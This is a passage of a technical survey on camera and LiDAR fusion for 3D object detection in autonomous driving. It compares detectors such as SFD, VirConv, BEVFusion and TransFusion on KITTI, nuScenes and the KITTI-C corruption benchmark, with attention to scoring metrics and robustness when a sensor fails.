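The lead that Vora and colleagues described lasted for several years. The table gives the best 3D scores for cars among the detectors compared in their paper and in two later ones, *Sparse Fuse Dense* (2022) by Wu, Peng and colleagues and *Virtual Sparse Convolution for Multimodal 3D Object Detection* by Wu, Wen and colleagues. All scores, including those of older detectors that the server has rescored, are test-server results at the moderate level with 40 recall levels.

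| Year | Best LiDAR-only detector | AP (%) | Best fusion detector | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SECOND | 72.55 | AVOD-FPN | 71.76 |
| 2019 | STD | 79.71 | MMF | 77.43 |
| 2020 | PV-RCNN | 81.43 | CLOCs-PVCas | 80.67 |
| 2021 | SE-SSD | 82.54 | none listed | – |
| 2022 | Graph-Po | 83.18 | SFD | 84.76 |

Part of the explanation is geometric. The best LiDAR detectors worked in the top view, where a car has the same size at any distance and cars rarely hide one another. Converting a LiDAR scan to that view is easy, but converting an image is hard. In a top-view grid, a column of space 1.5 m high above a 10 cm wide cell, 20 m ahead of the car, covers about 190 pixels. The line of sight through a single pixel crosses hundreds of cells, and the image doesn't show which of them the pixel belongs to. Fusion methods that linked cells to pixels therefore mixed features from unrelated places,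 a problem that Vora and colleagues call feature blurring.

Data augmentation probably mattered more. KITTI's usual training split has only 3,712 scans, so groups enlarge it by pasting in the laser points of labelled cars from other scans and by rotating, scaling and shifting objects. Doing the same to a photograph is much harder, because a pasted car has to hide whatever is behind it and a rotated scan no longer matches its image. Many fusion detectors had to do without these techniques.

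Wu, Peng and colleagues measured what this costs by training a LiDAR-only detector and a simple fusion version of it, each with and without the augmentation that LiDAR detectors normally use. The scores are 3D AP for cars on the validation images, at the moderate level:

| | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 85.47 | 78.49 |
| LiDAR and camera | 86.57 | 80.31 |

With the same augmentation, the fusion detector scores one or two points higher than the LiDAR-only detector. But a fusion detector trained without augmentation scores 5.2 points lower than a LiDAR-only detector trained with it, and for several years this was roughly the comparison on KITTI. When a network trains on only a few thousand scans, the loss of training variety can outweigh the benefit of the extra information, even though extra information would never hurt an ideal learner.

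KITTI's main ranking also favours LiDAR because it is for cars, which are large and easy to recognise from their shape, and its overlap threshold of 0.7 requires precise positioning, a strength of LiDAR. Among the detectors that Vora and colleagues compared, the best for pedestrians and cyclists in 2019 was F-ConvNet, a fusion method. It scored 43.38% for pedestrians and 65.07% for cyclists in 3D, compared with 42.47% and 61.59% for STD, the LiDAR-only leader for cars.

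### Virtual points

Painting adds information to existing laser points, but a car with ten points still has ten. Virtual points, also called pseudo points, increase the number. A depth-completion network takes the camera image and the laser points projected into it, and estimates a distance for every pixel. Reversing the projection then turns each pixel into a coloured 3D point.

SFD, the detector in *Sparse Fuse Dense*, brought this approach to the top of KITTI's 3D car ranking in November 2021. Its LiDAR branch, which builds on the LiDAR-only detector Voxel R-CNN, proposes boxes from real points alone. SFD divides each proposed box into 6 × 6 × 6 cells and computes two sets of features for each cell, one from the real points and one from the virtual points. A small network then assigns each set a weight between 0 and 1 before merging them, so the detector can rely on virtual points where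 real ones are scarce.

This removed both obstacles that fusion methods had faced while LiDAR-only methods led. The image data now had the same 3D form as the LiDAR scan, so SFD did not need to match pixels to cells of a top view. Wu, Peng and colleagues could also cut out a car's virtual points along with its real ones and paste both into another scene. SFD scored 84.76% on the test server, against 81.62% for Voxel R-CNN.

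The gain grew with distance and with the degree to which other objects hid the car, as one would expect if the virtual points were making up for missing laser points:

| Cars, validation images, 3D AP (%) | Without virtual points | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 94.42 | 95.28 | +0.86 |
| 20–40 m | 77.05 | 79.34 | +2.29 |
| Beyond 40 m | 15.03 | 21.91 | +6.88 |
| Partly hidden | 76.79 | 80.03 | +3.24 |
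| Mostly hidden | 57.46 | 62.68 | +5.22 |

For ordinary cars, the "beyond 40 m" range covers only about 3 m, because the test used KITTI's moderate level, which counts such cars only up to about 43 m. These results therefore can't show whether virtual points help at 60 or 80 m, where a vehicle on a fast road would need them.

Virtual points also depend on the LiDAR, despite their name. The camera supplies the pixels, but the depth network relies on laser measurements to estimate their depth. If the LiDAR stopped, SFD would lose its proposals and most of the basis for its virtual points at once. If the camera stopped, the LiDAR branch would still propose boxes, but it's unclear how well the merging layers would work without the virtual points. During training, an extra output layer in SFD predicts boxes from the LiDAR features alone, and Wu, Peng and colleagues say it can be removed afterwards.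 Keeping it would give the vehicle a LiDAR-only detector with little extra computation, though they don't propose this.

### VirConv: fewer points, and a filter for wrong depths

A KITTI image yields about 466,000 virtual points, roughly 27 times the number of laser points in the same view. Many of the virtual points are useless and some are wrong. Wu, Wen and colleagues addressed both problems in VirConv (2023).

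In VirConv's tests, the 97% of virtual points on nearby objects raised AP by only 0.18 points, since nearby cars already have plenty of laser points. The 3% on distant objects raised it by 2.2. VirConv therefore divides space into small cubes (voxels), sorts them into ten distance bands, keeps about a thousand randomly chosen voxels in each band up to 30 m, and keeps all voxels farther away. This removes about 90% of the voxels. In one version of the detector, it cut the runtime from 152 to 87 milliseconds and slightly raised AP.

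Wrong depths are the harder problem, and they occur mostly at the edges of objects. *What You See Is What You Detect* (2023) attributes them to gaps in the depth maps used for training and to network layers that tend to smooth their output. Together, these make the estimated depth of a pixel at the edge of a car drift toward the background. If the car is 20 m away and the wall behind it is 30 m away, an edge pixel may end up as a point in empty air at 24 m.

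The errors reported for PENet, the depth network that VirConv uses, are consistent with this. *ViKIENet* lists a mean absolute error of about 0.21 m and a root-mean-square error of 0.73 m, 3.5 times as large. Root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight, but if the errors were normally distributed it would be only about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. Most pixels must therefore be quite accurate and a minority badly wrong.

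The stray points are hard to tell from real background in 3D, but in the image they line up along the outlines of objects. VirConv's filter therefore projects the voxels back into the image and runs a second set of convolutions there, treating voxels that are next to each other in the image as neighbours. The network can then learn to recognise an edge and discount the points on it. This raised AP on the validation images from 88.32% to 90.29%.

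Wu, Wen and colleagues built three detectors with these parts. Their test scores for cars, at the moderate level and with 40 recall levels, are:

- VirConv-L, the fast version, which merges real and virtual points into one cloud and marks each point with its origin: 85.05%.
- VirConv-T, which processes the two kinds of points separately and refines its boxes several times on rotated and mirrored copies of the scene: 86.25%.
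- VirConv-S, which is VirConv-T with further training on 10,888 unlabelled KITTI scans, using the detector's own confident predictions as labels: 87.20%.

In the paper's test on virtual points alone, Voxel R-CNN scored 76.12%, compared with 85.29% on laser points. This doesn't show how the detector would perform if the LiDAR failed, because the depth network that generated the virtual points had the laser measurements. Without LiDAR, that network would have to guess depth from the image alone, which it was not trained to do, and the score would presumably collapse.

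Without a camera, VirConv-L would receive only real points. Training randomly removed some virtual voxels, which might limit the loss of accuracy, but it never removed all of them. A black image could be worse than no image, because the depth network would still use the laser points to fill in a depth for every pixel, with no visible edges to guide it.

### ViKIENet: virtual points only where there is an object

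ViKIENet (2025) chooses its virtual points by content instead of distance. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to objects, and ViKIENet keeps only the virtual points from those pixels. It attaches the class scores to these points, much as PointPainting does with real points. A fusion module then merges the features of the virtual and real points in the top view and again for each proposed box. Another module uses the accurate depths of the laser points to correct the features of the virtual points.

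The detector starts with about 36% as many voxels as VirConv-T, and because the voxels form compact clusters, the 3D part of the network needs about 14% as much arithmetic. The choice of segmentation network hardly matters. Five networks gave validation AP between 88.36% and 88.49%, since their outputs differed only near the edges of objects. How the detector merges the features matters more. Removing the attention mechanism from the fusion module lowered AP from 88.49% to 85.79%, barely above the 85.29% of Voxel R-CNN without virtual points.

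ViKIENet-R, which also processes rotated copies of the scene, scores 86.04% on the test server, slightly below VirConv-T's 86.25%. In a comparison on the same graphics card, ViKIENet-R processed 15 scans a second and VirConv-T processed 9.9. Both speeds exclude the depth network's running time, as is usual. SFD's 98 milliseconds include it, so they can't be compared with the 56 milliseconds that Wu, Wen and colleagues list for VirConv-L.

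If the LiDAR failed, ViKIENet would fail for the same reason as VirConv, but it might respond differently to a dead camera. On a black image, the segmentation network would probably find no objects, so the program would discard all the virtual points, including badly placed ones. In training, however, nearly every real car came with a cluster of virtual points, so the detector may have learned that laser points without such a cluster are unlikely to be a car. It may then reject cars that a plain LiDAR detector would find, though only an experiment could settle this.

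### Comparing scores from 11 and 40 recall levels

MV3D and Frustum PointNets published their results on the old scale, and PointPainting and its successors on the new one. For some detectors, both scores exist:

| Cars, moderate level, 3D AP (%) | Images | 11 levels | 40 levels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MV3D | test | 62.35 | 63.63 | +1.28 |
| Frustum PointNets | test | 70.39 | 69.79 | −0.60 |
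| Voxel R-CNN | validation | 84.52 | 85.29 | +0.77 |
| SFD | validation | 87.12 | 88.56 | +1.44 |
| VirConv-T | validation | 87.82 | 90.29 | +2.47 |

The shift varies by detector and can go in either direction, so no fixed correction applies. Frustum PointNets' lead over MV3D shrinks from 8.04 points to 6.16, while VirConv-T's lead over Voxel R-CNN grows from 3.3 to 5.0.

Most of this happens because the old scale has only 11 recall levels, and one of them is recall 1, which a detector reaches only if it finds every car. A detector that misses even one car gets zero at that level, so its AP can't exceed 10/11, or 90.9%, and good detectors cluster just below that limit. At the easy level, SFD leads Voxel R-CNN by only 0.33 points on the old scale (89.74% to 89.41%) but by 3.09 points on the new one (95.47% to 92.38%).

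Each recall level on the old scale is also worth up to 9.1 points, so a small improvement in recall can make AP jump. At the hard level, SFD beats Voxel R-CNN by 6.27 points on the old scale and by 2.88 on the new one. A detector that never reaches 90% recall can score at most 9/11, or 81.8%, on the old scale. Voxel R-CNN scored 78.93%, so it probably fell just short of 90% recall, while SFD scored 85.20% and must have reached it.

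MV3D's results are similarly uneven. Adding the camera raised its 3D AP by 0.10 points at the easy level, 6.08 at moderate and 1.26 at hard. It is hard to see why cameras would help so selectively, and a single recall level could account for most of the 6.08. Large gaps, such as the 20-odd points between MV3D and VirConv-T, are real on either scale, but a gap of two or three points between an old score and a new one is not meaningful.

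Papers sometimes mix the scales by accident. *Sparse Fuse Dense* lists the same three scores for the fusion detector MMF (88.40, 77.43 and 70.22) in its test results, which use 40 levels, and in its validation results, which use 11. One of the entries is almost certainly a copying mistake.

### How much the camera adds on clean data

The most direct measure of fusion is the gain over a similar detector that has no images. No such figure exists for Frustum PointNets, which can't run without them. For the others, the gains in 3D AP for cars are:

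| Fusion detector | Compared with | Images and recall levels | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MV3D | MV3D without images | validation, 11 | +0.10 | +6.08 | +1.26 |
| Painted PointRCNN | PointRCNN | test, 40 | −4.85 | −3.94 | −3.62 |
| SFD | Voxel R-CNN | test, 40 | +0.83 | +3.14 | +0.86 |
| VirConv-L | Voxel R-CNN | test, 40 | +0.51 | +3.43 | +3.16 |
| VirConv-T | Voxel R-CNN | test, 40 | +1.64 | +4.63 | +4.18 |
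| ViKIENet | Voxel R-CNN | validation, 40 | +3.20 | +3.20 | +3.21 |

Recent designs gain three to five points at the moderate level, but a small part of that does not come from the camera. VirConv-T refines its boxes repeatedly, which does not depend on images and accounts for 1.32 points of its validation score. This refinement comes partly from CasA, a LiDAR-only detector that scores 83.06% on the test server. VirConv-T's lead over CasA is 3.19 points, instead of 4.63. Adding unfiltered virtual points to Voxel R-CNN raised its validation score by 0.5 to 1 point, depending on where the detector merged them. Most of the benefit came from handling errors in the virtual points' depths well.

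Virtual points and painting also help different objects. Painting helped most with pedestrians and cyclists, whose class is hard to tell from a few laser points, and helped little with cars. When Wu, Peng and colleagues trained SFD, which uses virtual points, on all three classes together, cars gained 4.44 percentage points at the moderate level, pedestrians 3.77 and cyclists 1.82. This makes sense if virtual points mainly supply shape. A distant car's class is usually clear, but its box must be accurate to within a few tens of centimetres to count as correct, and more points on the car's surface help place the box.

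A gain of a few points may not justify the computation needed to estimate depth for half a million pixels ten times a second. For this reason, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2025) went back to LiDAR alone in *Beyond Virtual Points*. They removed the depth-completion step and report a large gain in speed for a small loss in accuracy. A LiDAR-only detector also keeps its full score when the camera fails.

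## BEVFusion and TransFusion: two ways to merge the sensors' features

BEVFusion and TransFusion are two influential fusion designs from 2022, developed on nuScenes, a larger dataset than KITTI. BEVFusion merges both sensors' features on one grid of the ground seen from above (a bird's-eye view, or BEV) and detects objects on that grid. TransFusion finds candidate objects with LiDAR, then collects image features for each candidate.

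### Why fusion research moved to nuScenes

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded the 1,000 scenes in *nuScenes*, each 20 seconds long, with two small electric cars. Each car carried six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. Annotators labelled objects in every direction twice a second. The detection task uses ten classes, including cars, buses, bicycles, pedestrians and traffic cones. About 12% of the labelled frames show night scenes and 19% show rain.

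The 700 nuScenes training scenes contain about 28,000 labelled frames, roughly 7.5 times as many as KITTI's usual training split. When Caesar and colleagues trained detectors on a KITTI-sized share of their data, the LiDAR detector PointPillars did about as well as a simple camera detector, but it was clearly better with more data. A ranking on KITTI may therefore partly reflect which method works best with few examples.

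The nuScenes LiDAR also leaves more gaps for cameras to fill. Its 32 beams span 40 degrees vertically, so they are about 1.3 degrees apart on average. The rear of a car 50 m away is 1.7 degrees tall and catches one or two beams, compared with four or five from KITTI's scanner. Detectors usually compensate by combining the last ten scans, about half a second of data, after correcting for the recording car's motion. With ten scans instead of one, PointPillars' mAP rose from 21.9% to 28.8%. It still detected thin objects poorly, scoring 1.1% AP for bicycles, while MonoDIS, a camera-only detector, scored 24.5%.

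### Scoring by distance: mAP and NDS

nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres. It computes AP at distance thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, then averages over the thresholds and the ten classes to get mAP. This is much more lenient than KITTI's overlap rule. A car box that is 30 cm too far to one side fails on KITTI but passes all four nuScenes thresholds. If all of a detector's car boxes were 2.4 m off but otherwise perfect, they would pass only the 4 m threshold, and the detector would get 25% AP for cars on nuScenes and zero on KITTI.

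The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds the quality of the matched boxes:

NDS = (1/10) · [5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum covers five average errors, measured on detections within 2 m of a labelled object. They are position (in metres), size (1 minus IoU after aligning the boxes), heading (radians), velocity (metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. Two detectors from the paper show the effect:

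| | PointPillars (LiDAR) | MonoDIS (camera) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP (%) | 30.5 | 30.4 |
| Position error | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Size error | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Heading error | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Velocity error | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Attribute error | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS (%) | 45.3 | 38.4 |

For PointPillars, the five terms (0.48, 0.71, 0.50, 0.68 and 0.63) add up to 3.00. Five times the mAP is 1.525, so NDS is 4.525 / 10, or 45.3%. MonoDIS scores zero on the velocity term because its velocity error exceeds 1, and its NDS is seven points lower despite an almost equal mAP.

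NDS can be misleading when a sensor fails, because a detector that misses most objects still gets partial credit for drawing accurate boxes around the few it finds. mAP reflects the missed objects more directly.

### Lifting image features onto the ground

To merge camera and LiDAR features on one ground grid, a detector has to decide how far away each part of the image is. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, introduced a way to do this without committing to a single distance. For each pixel of a feature map, a network outputs two things: a feature vector **c**, which describes what the pixel shows, and a probability α for each of a fixed list of depths. The program places a copy of the vector at every depth along the pixel's line of sight, scaled by the probability of that depth:

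c_d = α_d · **c**

This is the "lift" step. In the "splat" step, the program divides the ground into square cells and adds up all the copies that fall into the same cell, whatever their height.

Suppose a pixel shows the edge of a car, with a wall far behind it. The network predicts a 50% probability that the pixel's depth is 20 m, 30% that it is 21 m and 20% that it is 40 m. The pixel's feature vector is (2, −1, 4), which has far fewer entries than a real one, and its line of sight moves 10 cm to the left for every metre forward.

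| Depth | Probability | Distance to the left | Vector added to the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.5 | 2.0 m | (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) |
| 21 m | 0.3 | 2.1 m | (0.6, −0.3, 1.2) |
| 40 m | 0.2 | 4.0 m | (0.4, −0.2, 0.8) |

The three vectors add up to the original one, so the pixel's feature is divided among three places. With cells 0.4 m wide, the first two places are two or three cells apart, and the third is 20 m farther. The average depth is 24.3 m, but no feature lands there. A method that outputs one distance per pixel might put the point near that depth, as happened with virtual points.

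A fifth of the pixel's evidence for a car now lies at the wall, and later layers have to learn to discount such weak evidence. If the network had given 80% to 40 m instead, most of the evidence would be in the wrong place, and only the LiDAR features could correct it.

The whole vector goes to one place if the network predicts a single depth with certainty, but the network can spread it evenly along the line of sight if it can't narrow down the depth at all. Philion and Fidler's method needs no depth sensor in training or use, so this step can work without LiDAR.

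### Two detectors named BEVFusion

Two groups published detectors called BEVFusion in 2022, and both used this lifting method. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) were mostly at MIT, while Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) were at Peking University and Alibaba. Papers often call the MIT group's detector BEVFusion-MIT to distinguish the two.

Liu and colleagues wanted to use the camera features that are wasted when methods such as PointPainting attach image information to laser points. With a 32-beam LiDAR, fewer than 5% of the camera features match a laser point. Lifting keeps all the features, but it produces about two million points per frame, from six cameras with feature maps of 32 by 88 pixels and 118 depths per pixel between 1 and 60 m.

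Adding these points into grid cells took the existing software more than 500 milliseconds, too slow for a moving car. Liu and colleagues cut this to 12 milliseconds, partly by working out in advance which cell each point belongs to. This works because the cameras stay in the same position on the car. If one shifts, its features will be added to the wrong cells until someone recalibrates it.

A separate network processes the LiDAR points and flattens its features onto a grid of the same ground area. The program then joins the two grids cell by cell. If a cell has 80 numbers from the cameras and 256 from the LiDAR, the joined cell has 336. Convolutional layers then merge the features by combining each cell with its neighbours. This also compensates for small misalignments, which occur when an error in the estimated depth puts a camera feature a cell or two away from the matching LiDAR feature.

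Finally, the detection head outputs a heatmap for each class, with peaks at the estimated centres of objects. Other outputs give each object's size, heading and velocity.

Liang and colleagues follow the same plan with a different merging module. It applies one convolution to the joined grids, averages each feature channel over the whole grid, uses the averages to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies each channel by its weight. The detector can thus emphasise different channels in different scenes. But each channel has one weight for the entire grid, so this step can't increase the camera's influence only in the direction where the LiDAR has failed.

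They also train in two stages, first each sensor's network alone and then the combined detector. The LiDAR part is interchangeable, and they tested three versions with the same camera network. The scores are mAP on the nuScenes validation set:

| LiDAR network and detection head | Camera only | LiDAR only | Both | Gain over LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 22.9 | 35.1 | 53.5 | +18.4 |
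| CenterPoint | 27.1 | 57.1 | 64.2 | +7.1 |
| TransFusion-L | 22.7 | 64.9 | 67.9 | +3.0 |

Adding the same cameras improves a weak LiDAR detector by 18 points and a strong one by three, so a large gain from fusion may simply reflect a weak baseline.

### TransFusion: LiDAR first, then the image

*TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) merges the sensors' features object by object instead of cell by cell. Its detector uses object queries, each a vector that represents one possible object and gathers information about it. The detector works in four steps.

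1. A network converts the LiDAR scan into a grid of features, and from these computes a heatmap for each class. The program keeps the 200 strongest peaks. Each becomes a query, with the peak's position, the LiDAR features found there, and a code for its class.
2. In the first transformer layer, the queries exchange information with one another and collect more features from the LiDAR grid. A small network then turns each query into a preliminary box.
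3. The program projects the preliminary box into the camera image that should show the object. In the second transformer layer, the query gathers image features from around that spot.
4. Another small network computes the final box from the updated query.

The gathering in steps 2 and 3 uses attention, a calculation that compares a query with each feature, turns the comparisons into weights and adds up the features according to those weights. In step 3, Bai and colleagues multiply the weights by a mask centred on the projected box:

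M = exp(−distance² / (σ · r²))

Here r is the radius of a circle around the projected box, and σ sets how quickly the mask fades. With σ = 1, the mask is 1 at the centre, 0.37 at the edge of the circle and 0.02 at twice that distance. The query can therefore use any image feature on or near the object, including those that no laser point hits. A small calibration error also does less harm than in PointPainting, because the mask usually still covers the useful pixels.

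Accuracy depends heavily on starting the queries at LiDAR peaks. When Bai and colleagues replaced them with fixed positions and no class codes, the mAP of the LiDAR-only version fell from 60.0 to 24.0 after the same amount of training. But starting from LiDAR peaks also means the camera cannot contribute until LiDAR has proposed an object. If the scan is empty, the heatmap has no meaningful peaks, so the preliminary boxes are arbitrary and step 3 gathers image features from arbitrary places.

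An extra module lets the images influence the heatmap, which helps with objects that return few laser points. The heatmap still depends on LiDAR, because the module uses LiDAR features to collect the image features. The module alone raises mAP by only 1.6 points, compared with 4.8 for step 3 alone.

Losing the cameras harms TransFusion much less, because its preliminary boxes already exist. When Bai and colleagues blanked the features of all six images, mAP fell from 65.6 to 61.7, still above the 60.0 of the LiDAR-only version. TransFusion therefore has redundancy against camera failure but almost none against LiDAR failure.

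### Scores with both sensors working

The most useful comparison is between each design and its own LiDAR-only version. The LiDAR-only figures for the MIT detector come from Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion4CA*. All scores are from the validation set:

| Detector | mAP, LiDAR only | mAP, both sensors | Gain | NDS, LiDAR only | NDS, both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 65.1 | 67.5 | +2.4 | 70.1 | 71.3 |
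| BEVFusion, Liang and colleagues | 64.9 | 67.9 | +3.0 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| BEVFusion, Liu and colleagues | 64.7 | 68.5 | +3.8 | 69.3 | 71.4 |

The three LiDAR-only versions score within half a point of one another, so the differences in gain probably come from the fusion method and some differences in training. On the hidden test set, the fused detectors scored 68.9, 69.2 and 70.2 mAP, in the same order. Liang and colleagues later reached 71.3 by also rotating and scaling the ground grid during training, so training choices matter about as much as the choice among these designs. On the same graphics card, the MIT version took 119 milliseconds per frame and TransFusion took 157.

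As on KITTI, the camera helps most with distant objects and with classes that are hard to tell apart by shape. It raised TransFusion's score by 5.1 points for objects within 15 m and by 8.4 for those beyond 30 m. On the test set, the gain was 8.7 points for bicycles and less than one for cars. On the Waymo dataset, which has denser scans and only three broad classes, the camera added 0.6 points to the overall score. Bai and colleagues suspect that the denser scans and the broader classes both contributed to this smaller gain.

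### Whether independent branches make a detector robust

Liang and colleagues argued that earlier fusion detectors, including TransFusion, fail when LiDAR does because they use LiDAR data to look up image features. They said that each sensor's network should keep working without the other, and that BEVFusion achieves this because its camera branch takes no LiDAR input.

This kind of robustness requires independent branches, and the whole camera branch must be independent of LiDAR, including the lifting step. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, distinguish lifting guided by LiDAR measurements from lifting based on the image alone. LiDAR-guided lifting should be more precise while LiDAR works, but it loses that guidance when LiDAR fails.

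The camera branch must also detect enough on its own. Liang and colleagues' camera networks scored 23 to 27 mAP, far below the LiDAR scores. The camera-only version of Liu and colleagues' detector scored 33.3 mAP, against 57.6 for LiDAR alone and 66.4 for both sensors, all with the same short training schedule.

Finally, the layers after the merge must be able to detect objects from camera features alone. The camera-only scores don't measure this, because they come from detectors trained without LiDAR. The right test is to remove the LiDAR data from the finished fusion detector without retraining it. Liang and colleagues tested partial LiDAR loss, after further training on the same kinds of fault, but not complete loss.

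Later groups ran the test, and their results contradicted the claim. Zhang and colleagues retrained both versions of BEVFusion and measured 0.0 mAP without LiDAR. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFUSION*, measured 1.1 mAP for the MIT version. The camera branch still ran in these tests, but the layers after it could make almost no use of its output.

As a simplified example, suppose the head reports a car when a merged value exceeds 1.0, and in training the LiDAR features usually contributed 0.9 and the camera features 0.3. Without LiDAR the value is 0.3, so the head doesn't report the car, even though the camera branch responds to it exactly as before. Ordinary training doesn't correct this because both sensors are always present.

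Training may also leave the camera branch underdeveloped. Luo and colleagues argue that when LiDAR alone solves most of the task, the camera branch gets little useful feedback from errors. In a supporting experiment, the MIT version of BEVFusion reached 64.7 mAP after six epochs (passes through the training data), no better than the fully trained LiDAR-only version. When they attached an extra detection head to the camera branch during training, so that it had to find objects by itself, the fused detector reached 68.7 mAP after six epochs.

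When a sensor returns bad data instead of none, the merging layers also mix the corrupted features into the grid that the detection head uses. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) call this "feature leakage" in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*.

### Which designs recent work builds on

BEVFusion remains a common starting point for new methods. Dong et al. describe fusion on a ground grid as the dominant approach, and their method adds a small correction module to a BEVFusion detector whose weights stay fixed. Luo et al. and Essl et al. modified the MIT version in 2026, and Zhang et al. modified both versions. Because BEVFusion merges the features on one grid, researchers can change the merging layers or add a module after them without changing the rest of the detector.

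TransFusion is now used mainly for its parts. Liang and colleagues used its LiDAR-only version in their best detector, and several newer detectors use object queries to combine the sensors. When Dong and colleagues ran published detectors on the clean validation set, MoME, which is query-based, scored highest at 72.1 mAP. CMT, also query-based, scored 70.1, and BEVFusion scored 69.2.

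## KITTI-C: 27 simulated faults applied to driving data

Removing a whole sensor is a crude test of a fusion detector, because many faults leave the data in place but damage it. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) wrote software that simulates 27 such faults, which they call corruptions, at five strengths each. They applied it to the validation data of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo and named the results KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. They ran 11 detectors on KITTI-C, ten on nuScenes-C and three on Waymo-C. They left the training data unchanged, so none of these detectors had learned from simulated faults.

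| Group | Faults | Data they damage | Missing from KITTI-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (4) | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight | Both sensors | – |
| Sensor (10) | Fewer points, missing patches, crosstalk from other LiDARs, narrower field of view, three kinds of noise | LiDAR | Narrower field of view |
| | Three kinds of noise | Camera | – |
| Motion (3) | Wrong correction for the car's own movement | LiDAR | Wrong correction |
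| | Smeared moving objects | Both | – |
| | Motion blur | Camera | – |
| Object (8) | Fewer points, missing patches and three kinds of noise, on the labelled objects only | LiDAR | – |
| | Objects sheared, scaled or rotated | Both | – |
| Alignment (2) | Sensors misaligned in space or in time | The match between the two | Misalignment in time |

KITTI-C uses 24 of the 27 faults. It omits the narrowed field of view because KITTI detectors already use only the front 90 degrees of the scan. It omits two others because they need positions and timestamps, which the detection images lack. Each of the 24 faults is applied at five strengths, producing 120 damaged copies of the 3,769 validation scenes, more than 750 GB of data.

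### How the software simulates fog, thin scans and camera noise

The fog simulation starts from a number α, which sets how quickly fog weakens light. Its five values are 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre, or visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so the share of the echo that survives from an object at distance R is

e^(−2 · α · R)

The laser echo from a car 20 m away keeps 82% of its clear-air strength in the thinnest simulated fog and 9% in the thickest. At 40 m, it keeps 67% and 0.8%. The software also computes the echo from the fog droplets and, where that echo is stronger than the car's, moves the laser point to the droplets' position. For the camera image, it adds fog at one of five preset levels and a grey layer of 10% to 50% opacity.

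The software thins out a scan by deleting 6%, 12%, 18%, 24% or 30% of the laser points at random. This fault is mild, since the rear of a car at 50 m, which returns about 43 points to KITTI's scanner, still has about 30 at the strongest level. KITTI-C has no fault that switches off whole beams, which would leave gaps instead of a slightly sparser pattern, but nuScenes-R, a benchmark of sensor failures, includes one.

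The simplest camera noise adds a random amount to each pixel value, which ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The amount is at most ±0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38, depending on the severity level. At the strongest level, a mid-grey pixel (0.5) can end up anywhere from 0.12, nearly black, to 0.88, nearly white. This noise simulates a defective camera or low light.

Dong and colleagues chose how strong to make the faults so that people could still find the objects in the damaged data. The exceptions are missing patches and a narrower field of view, which can remove an object from the scan entirely.

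### Corrupted AP and relative loss

KITTI-C's main result is the average AP over all faults and strengths:

AP_cor = (1/|C|) · Σ_c [ (1/5) · Σ_s AP_c,s ]

C is the set of faults, and AP_c,s is the detector's AP under fault c at strength s. The relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of the clean score that the faults take away:

RCE = (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean

For PV-RCNN, the LiDAR-only detector with the best scores, this is (84.39 − 72.59) / 84.39, or 14.0%. The main results are for cars at KITTI's moderate level, with 40 recall levels and an overlap threshold of 0.7:

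| Detector | Sensors | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Relative loss | Worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImVoxelNet | Camera | 11.49 | 3.05 | 73.5% | Snow, 0.22 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 81.59 | 70.45 | 13.7% | Shear, 41.64 |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 78.41 | 65.48 | 16.5% | Rain, 36.18 |
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | 84.39 | 72.59 | 14.0% | Shear, 47.72 |
| EPNet | Both | 82.72 | 67.81 | 18.0% | Snow, 34.58 |
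| Focals Conv | Both | 85.88 | 71.87 | 16.3% | Snow, 34.77 |

The scores under corruption in this table are averages over different sets of faults. Camera noise can't affect a detector without a camera, so the average covers 19 faults for LiDAR-only detectors, 12 for camera-only detectors and all 24 for fusion detectors. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the averages across these types.

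### Motion faults

The paper concludes that motion faults do the most harm. Averaging its published scores by group gives these relative losses:

| Detector | Sensors | Benchmark | Weather | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | KITTI-C | 22% | 35% |
| Focals Conv | Both | KITTI-C | 41% | 24% |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | nuScenes-C | 11% | 53% |
| BEVFusion | Both | nuScenes-C | 10% | 30% |

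The conclusion holds for the LiDAR-only and fusion detectors on nuScenes-C and for four of the six LiDAR-only detectors on KITTI-C. The other two, PointPillars and 3DSSD, lose more to weather. For fusion detectors on KITTI-C, weather does more damage than motion, and misalignment between the sensors does more damage than either.

To smear a moving object, the KITTI-C software cuts it into three parts and shifts the middle one by half of a distance c and the last one by c, which ranges from 20 to 60 cm. KITTI's scanner sweeps across the side of a car 10 m away in about 6 milliseconds, so the car would need to drive at about 117 km/h to smear by 20 cm and at about 350 km/h to smear by 60 cm. The weakest level therefore corresponds to a fast car on a motorway, and the strongest is outside normal traffic.

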